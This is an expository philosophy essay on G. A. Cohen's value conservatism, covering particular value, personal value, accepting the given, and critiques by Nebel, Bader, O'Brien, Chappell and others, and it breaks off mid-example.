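# G. A. Cohen on valuing a thing for its value and valuing the particular thing

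## What problem was Cohen trying to solve?

G. A. Cohen (1941–2009) was a Canadian-born political philosopher who made his name with a defence of Marx's theory of history and spent much of his later career arguing for equality. In the last philosophical essay he finished, "Rescuing Conservatism: A Defense of Existing Value", he asks whether we can be right to keep a valuable thing when we could replace it with a more valuable one. One of his examples is a fine statue that a sculptor could replace with a somewhat better one, but only by destroying the first. Suppose the sculptor needs the bronze and can get it nowhere else. Should the owner hand the statue over?

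Maximising consequentialism implies that the owner should melt down the old statue to make the new one. Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, gives a standard formulation of the view: an act is permissible only if nothing else the agent could do would yield more total value. Suppose the old statue is worth 10 and the new one 11, with the sculptor's labour and the owner's grief already counted. Replacing the old statue then adds one unit of value, so the owner ought to do it. The size of the gap makes no difference. In a parallel case about an old building and a new office block, Sass shrinks the gap to a tenth, a hundredth and then a thousandth of a unit, and the maximiser still has to prefer the replacement.

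The problem is more serious for lives and relationships than for statues. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, points out that classical utilitarians, who measure value by happiness, believe we can have a duty to end one worthwhile life to create another. Ideal utilitarians such as G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall, who count beauty and love as goods alongside pleasure, seem committed to ending a loving relationship whenever that would make way for a somewhat better one.

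Many people balk at this, but their objection is hard to identify, since the sum already includes everything that has value. If they object that the new statue will lack the old one's history, the maximiser can count that history towards the old statue's value and compare the two again. Sass thinks this reply deals with many cases. In the difficult case, the new statue still has more value, and the remaining objection is that the old statue itself exists and would be gone. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, thinks nearly everyone feels some such loyalty to what they have, and reports Cohen's remark that "everyone who is sane" has the disposition in some measure. But a common attitude is not necessarily justified, and Quigley admits that we might do better to train ourselves out of it.

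Value pluralism does not explain the hesitation over the statue. It is the view that there are several basic kinds of value, so that a gain in one need not make good a loss in another, but here both options have the same kind of value, beauty, and one has more of it. Pluralism does explain some regrets well. Someone who gives up playing in a band for a better-paid job has more money and less music, and the money does not replace the music. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) says that he is interested in ways of valuing a thing that do not depend only on how much value it has or on what type of value that is. Cohen did hold a pluralist view, as Wolff (2011) records in *Gerald Allan Cohen*, a memoir for the British Academy, but his conservatism needs more than pluralism, which concerns the type of value.

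### The words for value

Cohen distinguishes value from its bearer, the particular thing that has it. A hand-sewn quilt, for example, bears the value of beauty. Two quilts can be equally beautiful, but they are still two bearers.

A thing has instrumental value as a means to something else. In Nebel's example, you pick up a $10 bill that a stranger dropped, just as one of your own blows away into the stranger's hands. Neither of you has anything to regret, because either bill buys the same things. A thing has final value when it is valuable for its own sake. A friendship, for example, is worth having even if it brings no money or useful contacts. Everyone in this debate accepts trading up among things of merely instrumental value, such as replacing an old kettle with a faster one. They disagree about trading up among things with final value.

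Cohen uses the term "intrinsic value", which he defines as "the value that something has in itself, independently of its consequences". Nebel objects that this conflates the value a thing has because of its internal properties with the value it has apart from its consequences, which many philosophers distinguish. A dress that belonged to Princess Diana, an example Nebel takes from the philosophers Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen, has the second kind of value but not the first. People value the dress for its own sake, without needing it to be good *for* anything, but they do so because of its relation to Diana, who wore it, so a copy with the same stitching would not do.

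Later authors have therefore replaced Cohen's term "intrinsic value", Nebel with "noninstrumental value" and Sass with "final value". The choice of term determines what Cohen's view covers. If only internal properties counted, the view would protect the dress only as much as its cut and cloth deserved. Nebel thinks it is intuitively clear that we have reason to keep the dress even if we could have something equally valuable instead, so he takes Cohen to mean any value that is not instrumental, whatever its source. Cohen's "intrinsic value" is best read as final value in this wider sense.

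### The thesis and its limits

Cohen defends value conservatism, the view that there is a distinctive reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when something of greater value could replace it. Commentators disagree about which things his claim covers. Nebel takes it to cover any existing thing that has final value, whereas O'Brien (2021), in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, takes it to cover only some valuable things.

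The reason to keep a valuable thing is pro tanto, meaning that it counts in favour of an act but other reasons can outweigh it. A promise to meet a friend for lunch is still a reason to go on the day your child breaks an arm, but your child's need outweighs it. So value conservatism does not forbid replacing a valuable thing with a better one. Cohen calls his attitude a "bias". If the bias never prevailed, however, the conservative and the maximiser would always act alike, and Cohen needs it to prevail at least when the improvement is small. He criticises people who keep what they have "only so long as nothing even slightly more valuable comes along".

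Bader (2013), in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that contains the essay, puts the structure into symbols. Let *x* be the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra weight that the bias gives to the existing thing. Then one should replace only if

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*).

Suppose the old statue has a value of 10 and the bias in its favour, Δ, is 3. A new statue worth 11 improves on it by only 1, so the owner should keep the old one. A new statue worth 14 improves on it by 4, which exceeds the bias, so the owner should let the old one go. The maximiser in effect sets Δ at zero, and someone who opposed all replacement would set it at infinity. Bader doubts that extra weight is the right way to capture what Cohen was after, but the inequality shows what it means for a bias to be less than absolute. An owner who turns down the statue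 worth 11 ends up with one unit of value less than was available. Cohen accepts this, and calls conservatism "an expensive taste" because its adherents give up some value to keep the things that have it.

Cohen would not say how large Δ is. In a 2007 draft, quoted at length in *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry 2007), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, he warns readers not to expect a ruling on how much the conservative truth should count against other truths. Philosophers, he says, care more about which ingredients go into the cake than about the proportions. Harry replies that proportions are a philosophical matter too, since people who have to act want to know how much one value weighs against another. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, commenting under the post, thinks that Cohen has merged two claims. The claim that philosophers take no interest in how values compare is false, since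 there are plenty of discussions of equality against utility, but they may well be no better than anyone else at exact comparisons. Hurka's division seems right, but Cohen still needs to give at least a rough comparison, because without one a person who replaces everything can always claim to have had the bias and found it outweighed.

Cohen says that the conservative declines, "within limits", to replace a thing with something more valuable. Eaton (2013), in *The Personal, the Political, and the Intellectual*, notes his concession that people whose neighbourhoods are "really lousy" may welcome the new. Eaton asks who is to judge which neighbourhoods are lousy, and recalls that in New York and London it has often been planners and their builder allies, at the expense of poorer residents. Sass adds cases in which almost nobody would want to conserve, such as when a painter destroys one canvas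 while making a better one, or a country replaces its constitution because times have changed.

### A socialist's conservatism

Cohen was an unlikely conservative. According to Wolff, he grew up in a Jewish Marxist family in Montreal, among factory workers, and his mother was an active member of the communist party. He came to Oxford from McGill University in 1961 and taught at University College London from 1963. In 1978 he published *Karl Marx's Theory of History: A Defence*, which applied the methods of analytic philosophy to Marx. He later said that he no longer knew how to tell whether the theory was true. From the 1980s he argued for socialism on moral grounds instead, and in 1985 he took up the Chichele chair of social and political theory at All Souls College, Oxford.

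Cohen's view of equality is a form of luck egalitarianism, the view that people may fairly bear the results of their own choices, but not the results of bad luck. In a passage that New Left Review reproduces, he says that his "root belief" is that a distribution is unjust when its inequalities reflect "myriad forms of lucky and unlucky circumstance". He could keep his conservatism out of questions of justice because the conservative reason to preserve things applies to things that have value, and an unjust distribution gains no claim to survive from already being in place, however long it has lasted. He stayed firmly opposed to the Conservative Party and the political right, and the 2007 draft had the subtitle "rescuing conservatism from the conservatives".

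Cohen found some support for the combination in Marx, who thought revolution was necessary to save the fruits of civilisation from capitalism. According to Eaton, Cohen concedes that he may be misappropriating the idea, since Marx had productive capacity in mind more than paintings or colleges. Switzer (2023), in *Placed*, reads the whole essay as an anticapitalist philosophy of valuing.

Some doubt that the partition holds. McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism*, argues that luck egalitarianism conflicts with Cohen's appreciation of the given world, and that a conservative of Cohen's kind should ask only that everyone have enough. The tension is understandable, since luck egalitarians treat what luck has handed out as something to correct. Eaton's more practical worry is that removing injustice will disturb things people cherish, because injustice is built into much of what exists. Housing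 New York's homeless by raising wages, he says, would among other things raise the price of breakfast in the neighbourhood restaurant where he was writing. The cake remark allows Cohen to grant this, since he never claimed that the reason to conserve outweighs the reason to be just, but he gives no guidance on how to choose between them.

### The essay and its two versions

Otsuka (2012) says in the *Editor's Preface* to the collection that Cohen set out the case for conservatism in response to a proposal that All Souls accept outside funding. By November 2007 a draft was circulating under the title "A Truth in Conservatism", and it used the college as a leading example. One reader of Harry's post objected that the independence Cohen was praising rested on the college's investments, so a Marxist was in effect defending an institution that lived on rents.

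Others persuaded Cohen to take All Souls out of the essay because, Otsuka says, they feared that critics would mock the argument as the parochial concern of a man in an elite establishment. The version Cohen sent in March 2009 to the editors of a volume in honour of the American moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon used a fictional liberal arts college instead, and left out a short section called "Identity and Tradition". Cohen died that August, and the volume, *Reasons and Recognition*, came out in 2011. In 2012 Otsuka included the essay in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a posthumous collection of Cohen's more personal writings. He restored both All Souls and the missing section, remarking that this preserved a thing of value that might otherwise be lost.

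Cohen was right to fear mockery. Reviewing the collection, Eaton observes that a professor with panelled rooms and a light teaching load might well be against further change. That remark concerns Cohen's motives, and it is easy to set aside in the 2011 version, where the argument does not refer to his own college.

The essay was published twice with different page numbers, which can confuse readers. It runs from page 203 to page 230 in the Scanlon volume and from 143 to 174 in the collection. Nebel, Sass and Bader cite the collection. Quigley's page numbers match the Scanlon volume, although he mostly gives the year as 2012.

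Both versions give three grounds for the bias. The first is what Cohen calls particular value, which we respond to when we value something as the particular valuable thing it is, and not merely for the value in it. The second is personal value, which a thing has for someone because of its special relation to that person. The third is accepting the given, the idea that some things should be accepted as they are and not treated as material to be improved. In a prelude that borrows from Hegel, Cohen says that in each case "the subject is at peace with the object". He gives most of his pages to particular value, and most of the later debate has also focused on it.

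## How does valuing a particular thing differ from valuing the value in it?

The bronze statue could belong to Anna or Ben. Anna cares about beauty, and she would keep the statue because it has a good deal of beauty. Ben cares about the statue itself, because it is beautiful. He is responding to what Cohen calls particular value.

Anna and Ben both dust the statue, insure it and would be upset to find it broken, so for years nobody could tell their attitudes apart. Beauty is Ben's reason for valuing this particular statue, whereas Anna values the statue only as something that has beauty. If acid rain wore the bronze down to a lump, Ben would therefore no longer have the kind of reason Cohen describes to keep it.

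Suppose thieves melt the statue down for scrap. Anna regrets that the world has 10 fewer units of beauty in it, and Ben regrets that the statue is gone. Then the insurers pay for a new statue that also has 10 units of beauty. Apart from the inconvenience, Anna has nothing left to regret, because the lost beauty has been replaced. Ben still does, because the new statue is not the one he lost. If the new statue has 11 units, Anna ought to be glad the theft happened, while Ben can be pleased with the new statue and still regret losing the old one.

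If the sculptor offers a replacement worth 10, Anna doesn't mind either way and Ben refuses. Anna accepts anything better than that, whereas Ben, with the same bias of 3, accepts only a statue worth more than 13. When they both accept, Anna thinks she made a good bargain, while Ben thinks he did the right thing but that something bad happened in doing it. So two people can make the same trade and value the thing they give up differently, which is important to Cohen's argument.

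(Another owner might refuse every offer because her grandfather made the statue. That is personal value, which Cohen treats separately.)

Quigley summarizes Cohen's position as the advice to "value valuables, not value", but he finds the distinction somewhat difficult and wonders what valuing value would mean. His worry is fair, since nobody collects beauty apart from beautiful things. The distinction is clearest when we ask what would make up for losing a valuable thing. For Anna, enough beauty anywhere else would make up for the loss.

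Plato's *Symposium* contains an early defence of something like Anna's attitude. Socrates recounts what a wise woman named Diotima taught him, that someone who falls in love with one beautiful person should come to see that this person's beauty is the same as another's, and should move on until he loves beauty itself. Nebel discusses this view alongside Cohen's and notes that scholars such as Gregory Vlastos have attributed it to Plato. A lover who had fully learned Diotima's lesson would have no reason to mind which beautiful person he was with.

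Anna's view differs slightly from Diotima's, because Anna wants the world to contain as much beauty as possible, while Diotima values beauty itself, which does not increase when a sculptor finishes a statue. But both think a beautiful thing matters only because of something it shares with other beautiful things. Nebel compares value, on this conception, to mass. If you replace one 3-gram object with another, no mass is lost.

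### The vessel argument

Cohen thinks Anna is making a mistake. In a passage Nebel quotes, he says that whoever "happily" replaces a fine statue with one that is only somewhat better mistreats the old statue by treating it as if it had only "the merely instrumental value of being a vessel of aesthetic value".

1. The statue has final value.
2. Anyone who values a thing of final value merely as a means mistreats it.
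3. Someone who cares only about the value in the statue has no reason to regret its destruction once something at least as valuable takes its place.
4. To find nothing to regret in such a loss is to value the statue merely as a means, namely as a vessel for a certain amount of beauty.
5. So someone who cares only about the value in the statue mistreats it.
6. So we should value the statue itself, and we have reason to regret its destruction even when a better statue replaces it.
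7. So we have reason to keep the statue even when we could replace it with a somewhat better one.

Premise 2 sounds like Kant's rule about how to treat people, applied to a bronze statue. Nebel supports it with a more general principle from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, that we should treat each thing "as having the profile of value it has". A profile includes the kind of value as well as the amount. Someone who insures the statue for the right sum can still get its profile wrong by responding to it as they would to money. Nozick also says that when we respond to another person's value, we act for that person's sake and not just for the sake of the value. On his account, a nurse who sat up all night with a patient to increase total human welfare would be mistaken about the kind of value the patient has, despite being right about the amount.

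Premise 3 is close to true by definition, since it only describes Anna, so the argument depends mostly on premise 4. Cohen supports premise 4 by observing that you can decide to value a painting until a better one turns up, but you cannot decide to cherish it on those terms, even if you know that you will give it up when a better one appears. He concludes that someone who cheerfully lets a Tintoretto go for a slightly better Picasso was not cherishing the Tintoretto.

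Nebel agrees with Cohen that we should care about valuable things and not merely about their value, but he doubts that we must therefore regret losing a thing when we gain another of equal value. Suppose you lose one of Princess Diana's dresses in acquiring another that is valuable in the same way and to the same degree. Nebel does not find it obvious that you have more to regret than if both dresses had merely been useful. He finds no explanation in Cohen of why the loss of a thing is regrettable over and above the loss of its value.

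The dress case casts some doubt on premise 4, but the judgement about people goes firmly the other way, since nobody thinks that a second child makes up for the death of the first. The premise therefore looks well supported for some things of final value and doubtful for others, and Cohen wants it to hold for all of them. He also hedges when he says that the happy replacer treats the statue "(so to speak)" as an instrument. He needs the qualification, because a statue does not bring about its beauty in the way that a hammer drives in a nail.

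### Three ways to state the bias

Even if the argument works as far as step 7, it is still unclear what the reason to keep the statue is, and in particular what the statue's existence has to do with it. In *Conservatism Reconsidered*, O'Brien separates three versions of the thesis, C1, C2 and C3.

According to C1, the fact that a valuable thing exists is a reason to conserve it. This gives the old statue no advantage, though it sounds like what Cohen means. If the owner makes the swap, the new statue will exist too, and its existence will be just as good a reason to conserve it. Bader makes the same objection in terms of weights. If existing adds 3 to the old statue's 10, it will also add 3 to the new statue's 11, so the new statue's total will still be higher by 1.

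C2 ties the reason to conserve a thing to the time at which the thing exists. There is reason to conserve the old statue while it exists, but there is not yet any reason to conserve a statue that nobody has cast. For example, suppose a thing, *o*, is worth 10 in each of three periods. At the end of the first period, its owner can either leave it alone or replace it with another thing, *p*, worth 12 in each of the two remaining periods.

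| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep *o* | *o*: 10 | *o*: 10 | *o*: 10 | 30 |
| Replace *o* with *p* | *o*: 10 | *p*: 12 | *p*: 12 | 34 |

The maximiser replaces *o* because doing so gives a total of 34 rather than 30. The first period is the same in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from the last two periods, where *p* supplies 24 and *o* would have supplied 20.

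On C2, the owner deciding at the end of the first period has a reason to conserve *o* but no corresponding reason to choose *p*. Suppose this bias towards *o* is worth 3 for each period in which *o* carries on. Then *o* counts for 26 over the last two periods against 24 for *p*, and the owner keeps it. If the bias is worth only 1 per period, *o* counts for 22, and the owner replaces it with some regret. In this grid, the bias has to exceed 2 per period for a follower of C2 to act differently from the maximiser. The same arithmetic shows again why C1 makes no difference to the choice. If every existing thing gets 3 extra in each period, the totals become 39 and 43, and the gap is still 4.

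C2 has a problem when the owner plans ahead, because it can lead her to reverse a decision without learning anything new. Suppose she must decide before the first period, when neither *o* nor *p* exists, whether to schedule the replacement. On C2 she has no reason yet to conserve *o*, so she compares 30 with 34 and books the sculptor. At the end of the first period *o* exists and she has a reason to conserve it, so she cancels.

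A related difficulty concerns things that do not exist yet but certainly will. Quigley describes a valuable thing that will come into existence in the next few years whatever anyone does, and that we could act now to save from destruction in the distant future. A conservative would surely want to act, but on C2 she has no conservative reason to do so until the thing exists. Cohen did not want to limit his view to things that exist now. Bader quotes his remark that future existents can be subject to "the same abuse, and the same respect, now, as present ones", and Quigley quotes another, that in a reworked essay "the emphasis on particular valuable things that now exist would be relaxed".

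C3 drops the reference to the present, so that there is reason to conserve whatever will exist regardless of our choice. In the grid, this reason applies to *o*, which exists in the first period on either row, but not to *p*, which exists only if the owner chooses to have it. This holds no matter when she decides. If the reason counts for 3 a period in *o*'s favour, the planner who decides before the first period compares 39 for keeping *o* with 37 for replacing it (13 for *o* in the first period, then 24 for *p*). She therefore never books the sculptor, so she has no booking to cancel later.

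C3 is the best of the three, and Bader reads Cohen in much this way, but he finds two problems with the idea. One arises if the owner gives in and replaces *o* with *p*. From then on *p* exists whatever anyone does, and the reason to conserve applies to *p* too. So she ought to have lamented the prospect of the swap, but once it is over she ought to be glad of it or at least not mind. C2 has this consequence as well.

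Bader's other problem is whether the bias really concerns particular things. Suppose the old statue is certain to be lost and a particular new one is sure to replace it. Both will exist whatever the owner does, so the bias favours both equally and gives her nothing to regret. Now suppose she can choose between two designs for the new statue. One of the new statues will exist, but neither will exist regardless of her choice. It would be strange if having this choice made the loss of the old statue more regrettable. But if it doesn't, Bader argues, the bias was never towards a particular statue. It was towards having something fill the place, which is closer to Anna's attitude than to Ben's.

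All three versions assume a bias in favor of things that already exist. But caring about a particular thing may not involve any such bias, since a sculptor could care only about the particular works she is about to make.

### Valuing each thing and trading it anyway

The objection that a theory treats things as mere vessels for value is older than Cohen's essay, and it is usually made against utilitarianism's treatment of people. Peter Singer, himself a utilitarian, said that on one version of the theory it is as if sentient beings were "receptacles of something valuable", so that breaking one does not matter if its contents can be moved to another without spilling. In *Value Receptacles* (2015), Richard Yetter Chappell accepts that some utilitarians deserve the charge but argues that others do not.

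Chappell begins with a utilitarian who cares about pleasure and pain as such, whoever feels them. She relieves Bob's agony because she wants there to be less agony. If she came to believe that Bob's pain was somehow good for him, she would still want to end it. Chappell thinks this attitude is perverse, and recommends that utilitarians value pleasure because it is good for the person who feels it. On that view, Bob's pain matters because of his interests.

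That change does not yet answer Cohen, because someone can care about people's interests and still treat the people as interchangeable. In Chappell's example, Connie the Consequentialist is faced with two poison victims but has enough anti-venom for only one. Total welfare will be the same whichever she saves, so she feels completely indifferent, as she would between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell says she is making a deep moral mistake. He says that being happy to accept a substitute is generally the mark of valuing a thing as a means, and he cites Cohen's essay to support the demand that a moral theory give final value to particular individuals and not only to the general welfare.

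Chappell agrees with Cohen up to this point, and he also explains what Cohen's "so to speak" could mean. A $5 bill does not cause your wealth, but it is part of it, and you value the bill only for its contribution to the whole. Chappell calls this constitutive instrumentality. He suggests that a massage of the left foot and an equally pleasant massage of the right are means to pleasure in the same sense, and that it is fine to be indifferent between them. Connie's error is to think of people as interchangeable in the same way.

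Chappell then distinguishes two utilitarian theories of value. On the one he rejects, only total welfare has final value, and each person's welfare counts only as a portion of it. On the one he defends, token-pluralistic utilitarianism, each person's welfare is a separate final good, of the same type and weight as everyone else's. (A token is an individual instance of a type.) Value pluralism, by contrast, requires several types of value, so a utilitarian who thinks welfare is the only type can still accept Chappell's view.

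On this theory, it is right to be torn between the two poison victims, because there is a separate and equally strong reason to save each of them. If Connie could greatly benefit one person by doing a smaller harm to the other, she should do it, but the benefit would not cancel the harm, which would still be regrettable for the second person's sake. Someone who spends $5 to earn $10 has nothing comparable to regret, since both sums go towards the same end.

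The same reasoning applies to the statue. Suppose a third owner, Clara, values each statue separately and for its own sake. When the sculptor offers one worth 11, she accepts, but she is sorry to see the old one go into the furnace, and the new statue does not remove her reason to be sorry. She differs from Anna because she regrets the loss of the statue itself, but she makes the same choice as Anna however much the offered statue is worth.

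Anna's attitude is possible, even if few utilitarians would admit to having it. Chappell (2018), in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, quotes an objection from the philosopher Seth Lazar, who suspects that the utilitarian with only one final good is a straw man. Lazar says total well-being just is everybody's well-being taken together, so anyone who values the total for its own sake must value each person's share in the same way. If he were right, Anna would value each statue for its own sake simply by valuing the total beauty, and the vessel charge would apply to no one. That would hurt Cohen more than Chappell. But the example of money counts against the objection. A miser's wealth consists entirely of sums of money, yet he may love the total without caring which bills make it up.

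A follower of Cohen might suspect that Clara's regret is insincere. She would melt the statue for a gain of a thousandth of a unit, and it is hard to believe that she cherishes something she would give up for so little. Chappell partly answers this by arguing that a person torn between two goods of equal weight may let a tiny inducement decide the choice while still feeling the full force of both. That seems right for the poison victims, where Connie must lose someone whatever she does. But Clara could send the sculptor home and lose nothing that exists.

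For people, utilitarians can also change what they count. Chappell grants that most of us would not welcome someone's dying in the prime of life and being replaced by a marginally happier substitute. He suggests counting the interruption of a person's plans and projects as bad in itself, in addition to the loss of future happiness. If the interruption is bad enough, it outweighs the substitute's small advantage, and the utilitarian reaches Cohen's verdict without any bias towards what exists. This doesn't help with the statue, which has no plans to interrupt.

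### What is left of the argument

Chappell's reply removes the support for step 7 of the vessel argument without challenging steps 1 to 6. Cohen had already hinted at the gap by condemning the owner who replaces the statue "happily." Clara makes the trade, but with the regret that step 6 requires.

Cohen's argument from regret to a bias works only if the old statue gives us a stronger reason than its value accounts for. Clara already has a reason to keep the old statue, and its strength matches the statue's value. That reason has a weight of 10, and the reason to have the new statue has a weight of 11. Her regret is a response to giving up the 10, which she had already counted, so it isn't a further reason to keep the old statue. Premises 1 to 4 are about the kind of attitude the statue deserves, and they don't establish how much it should count against a better one.

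One point in Chappell's own paper could help Cohen. Michael Otsuka, who later edited Cohen's collection, had proposed that it matters whether the people who lose out could have been helped. Suppose we can either benefit Jane, who exists now, or benefit the future. If the second option would make a definite future person, Jim, better off, then helping Jane leaves something to regret for Jim's sake. If it would instead bring a different, happier person into existence in Jim's place, then helping Jane leaves nobody whom we failed to help. Chappell is willing to grant that this difference affects what we should regret, but he denies that it has to change what we should do.

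Otsuka's contrast fits the statue. If Clara makes the swap, she loses a thing that existed, and she can regret the loss for its sake. If she declines, the new statue never exists, so she can't feel regret for its sake. Chappell thinks that she could still want the new statue to exist for the sake of the world, and regret its absence for that reason. Still, this difference between her options favours the old statue. Cohen and the utilitarian disagree about whether it should ever change her decision. Chappell leaves open the related question of whether we should prefer benefiting actual people to bringing new and happier ones into existence, and says that utilitarians could amend their theory of value if the answer is yes.

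Bader doubts that extra weight is what Cohen needs, because it doesn't answer Cohen's own complaint that people treat the bearers of value as dispensable. If an old statue is worth 13 instead of 10, something valuable enough can still replace it, so it is still a vessel for value. Bader thinks it more promising to say that existing things have a status we must respect, or to develop an account on which value cannot be separated from the thing that has it. Cohen sometimes writes in the first way, as when he says that it is "not right" to treat a valuable thing as a mere means. But he also wanted his view to be compatible with consequentialism and to guide choices about which of several valuable things to save, and he needed weights for those purposes. The vessel argument gives him a good case against Anna but does not yet give him a reason to prefer Ben to Clara.

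## What is personal value, and what is accepting the given?

The vessel argument applies only to things with final value, but people also refuse to part with things that have almost none. Cohen's example is a pencil eraser that he had used since he became a lecturer forty-six years earlier. In a passage that Eaton quotes, Cohen says that the eraser began as a cube and had worn down to a sort of ball. He writes, "I want my eraser, with its history", and says he would hate to lose it even if he could replace it with one of the same off-round shape and dingy colour.

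### Personal value

The eraser had what Cohen calls personal value, which rests on a thing's special relation to the person who values it. The person may have used it for years, inherited it or made it. Cohen could easily have bought an eraser that worked as well, and his own was no longer attractive, so its usefulness and beauty explain little of his reluctance to lose it.

Cohen's attitude to his eraser also differs from Ben's attitude to the bronze statue. Ben values that particular statue for its beauty, so he would lose that reason to keep it if acid rain ruined its beauty. Decades of rubbing wore down the eraser, but Cohen was no less attached to it.

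People can value a thing because of its relation to someone else without it having personal value for them. Museum visitors may value Princess Diana's dress because she wore it, even if they never met her, and anyone who cares about her can have the same reason. Cohen's reason to keep his eraser came from its relation to Cohen himself. An admirer who bought the eraser after his death might value it much as people value the dress, because of its history with somebody else.

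Personal value gives a reason only to the person who stands in the relation to the thing. A colleague who found Cohen's eraser would have had no reason of her own to prefer it to a new one, but she would have had a reason to give it back, because losing it would have upset him. Quigley, following a suggestion of Nebel's, explains such reasons as ordinary reasons not to harm people. If Cohen had stopped caring about the eraser, his colleague would also have lost her reason to return it.

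Several people can each have a reason of this kind to keep the same thing. Bader describes personal value as arising from a thing's relationships to various people. A family house, for example, may matter to one sister because she was born there and to another because she nursed their father there. McPherson gives the example that we might find a better house and still not want to move, because moving would mean giving up our home. He quotes Cohen's explanation that we need to belong to something, and so need some things to belong to us.

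Personal value can be outweighed like any other pro tanto reason. Eaton points out that Cohen himself left his old neighbourhood in Montreal for Oxford.

### The teenage mother

Homes and friendships usually have both personal and particular value, so our reluctance to replace them does not show which kind of value we are responding to. A case that the British philosopher Derek Parfit made famous helps to separate the two. A fourteen-year-old girl wants to have a child. If she waited several years, she would have a different child, whom she could give a better start in life. Her family advise her to wait, but she goes ahead and has a son. His life is well worth living, though harder than the other child's would have been. Years later she loves him and is glad that she didn't wait.

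Personal value easily explains her gladness. The boy is her son, and she has no such relationship to the child she might have had later. She can be glad without believing that her son's life is better than the other child's would have been, or that anyone else should prefer him. Her son has a more intimate reason to be glad, since he would not have existed if she had waited.

More surprisingly, particular value gives even a stranger to the family a reason to be glad that this boy exists, because he is valuable and anyone can value him as the individual he is. A maximiser can also be glad that there is one more good life in the world, but will still wish that the girl had waited, because the other life would have been better. Cohen's view gives the stranger a reason not to wish this.

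The strength of that reason depends on the size of the bias. Suppose the boy's life has a value of 50 and the other child's would have had a value of 55. If the bias in favour of the existing child is 8, the stranger should be glad on balance that the girl didn't wait. If it is only 3, he should wish that she had, though he still has some reason to be glad that she didn't. The mother also has her personal reason, so she may be right to be glad even when the stranger isn't.

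The family's change of mind is relevant to Bader's objection that a bias towards existing things makes us lament a replacement beforehand and welcome it afterwards. The boy's grandmother may change her mind in a similar way, since she advised her daughter to wait and is now glad she didn't. Few people would think her inconsistent, or expect her to keep wishing he had never been born. This is some evidence that our attitudes may properly change when a thing comes to exist. But she loves her grandson, so her change of mind doesn't show that a stranger's attitude should change too.

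A maximiser can explain why the mother's gladness is good without agreeing that it supports Cohen. Children do better with parents who love them wholeheartedly, and the love enriches the parents' lives too. We can therefore welcome her attachment even if it distorts her view of which outcome would have been better. Similarly, a patient may feel happier if he overestimates his chances of recovery, but his happiness isn't evidence that his chances are good.

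The mother would probably reject this account of her love. She takes herself to be responding to her son, not to the benefits of loving him. If she came to think of her love as a useful distortion, she might find it hard to keep loving him in the same way. But this point is about how love seems to the person who feels it. The stranger doesn't love the boy, so he would need some other reason to prefer the boy to the child who was never born.

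Most strangers would hesitate to say that they wished the boy had never existed. That may be because the wish sounds hostile, or because it is easy to confuse with wishing him dead, which a maximiser need not do. The same strangers may hope that fewer girls of fourteen will have children. Clara values each statue for its own sake but always accepts a better one. Someone with the same attitude towards people would care about the boy for his own sake and still think it would have been better if his mother had waited. That position seems reasonable, so the case supports personal value much more strongly than it supports particular value.

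### Accepting the given

Cohen says least about his remaining ground for conservatism, the idea that we must accept some things as given. According to McPherson, he set it aside as "too deep to explore here". Cohen describes the opposite attitude as "universal mastery" and calls it "repugnant, and, at the limit, insane". He thinks it violates the value of things and "contradicts our own spiritual requirements".

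One of Cohen's examples, which Quigley mentions, is a man who slowly replaces his "fleshly parts" with artificial ones. Any single replacement may be fine, since someone with a painful hip is better off with a new one. But it seems disturbing to think of a man who regards every part of himself as open to improvement.

Cohen introduces the idea of accepting the given with the New Testament scene in the Garden of Gethsemane, where Jesus, shortly before his arrest, asks God to spare him what is coming and then submits to God's will. Cohen describes the motif as the "abandonment of striving" and likens it to the lilies of the field, which are at peace with the world. He says that this "Gethsemane idea" is connected to his conservatism, but that the connection is "as yet to be mapped".

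The lilies are content with a world that provides for them, whereas Jesus accepts his own suffering and death. Conserving a valuable thing is more like the lilies' contentment, because the conservative wants to keep what is good. If accepting the given also means putting up with what is bad, it needs a limit, especially for a socialist who thinks we should correct unjust distributions. Cohen says we must accept *some* things as given, but he doesn't give a rule for deciding which.

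Cohen's footnotes suggest what he meant by accepting the given. McPherson reports that he cites *The Case against Perfection*, in which the American philosopher Michael Sandel criticises the genetic engineering of children. Sandel thinks that the best kind of parental love accepts children as gifts, and that parents who design their children treat them as products of their own will. Accepting the given differs from the other grounds in this case because parents may decline to choose their child's traits before there is any child to value, either as a particular individual or as theirs.

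Cohen also quotes the British philosopher David Wiggins, who asks what will become of our desires if we regard everything in the world as there for the taking. McPherson develops this worry into an argument. If nothing outside our own will limits our choices, they cease to seem important, and eventually we have no reason to want one thing more than another. He concludes that we must appreciate some things as they are before we can choose well. This seems plausible, but it doesn't tell us which things to leave alone. A woman who reveres mountains and accepts her friends as they are could satisfy McPherson's requirement and still melt down each of her statues to make a slightly better one.

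McPherson thinks that accepting the given is the basis of Cohen's other two grounds, since the given world includes both valuable things and our attachments to them. In McPherson's version, however, we affirm what is good and resist what is evil. This limits what we accept, which Cohen did not do, but it also brings accepting the given closer to particular value, because the reason to leave a thing alone is now that it is good.

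McPherson's account relies on gratitude, an idea he takes from the English writer G. K. Chesterton. For Chesterton, gratitude for existence has to be gratitude to God, although McPherson allows people without religious belief to speak of life as a "gift" in an extended sense. Cohen was an atheist. Three months before he died, he began a paper called "One Kind of Spirituality", and Otsuka explains in the *Editor’s Preface* that it was about feeling blessed in a way that neither affirms a god nor is merely metaphorical. Otsuka thinks the draft helps explain the opening of the conservatism essay, but Cohen called the draft "raw" and never finished it.

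In that opening, the "Hegelian Prelude", Cohen starts from Hegel's claim that Spirit, roughly the mind as it develops through history, becomes free when it is at home in what is other than itself. He leaves aside the part about freedom and keeps the idea of a subject at peace with its object. He finds this peace in the three grounds, which he names "valuing the valuable" (particular value), "valuing the valued" (personal value) and "accepting the given". A valuable thing has a claim on us even if nobody values it yet, but a merely valued thing has a claim only once someone cares about it.

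### One tree valued in four ways

Suppose Ruth has a beautiful old oak in her garden that her grandmother planted. It leans awkwardly over the lawn, and a nursery offers to replace it with a more beautiful, upright one. Ruth could have four reasons to value the tree she has.

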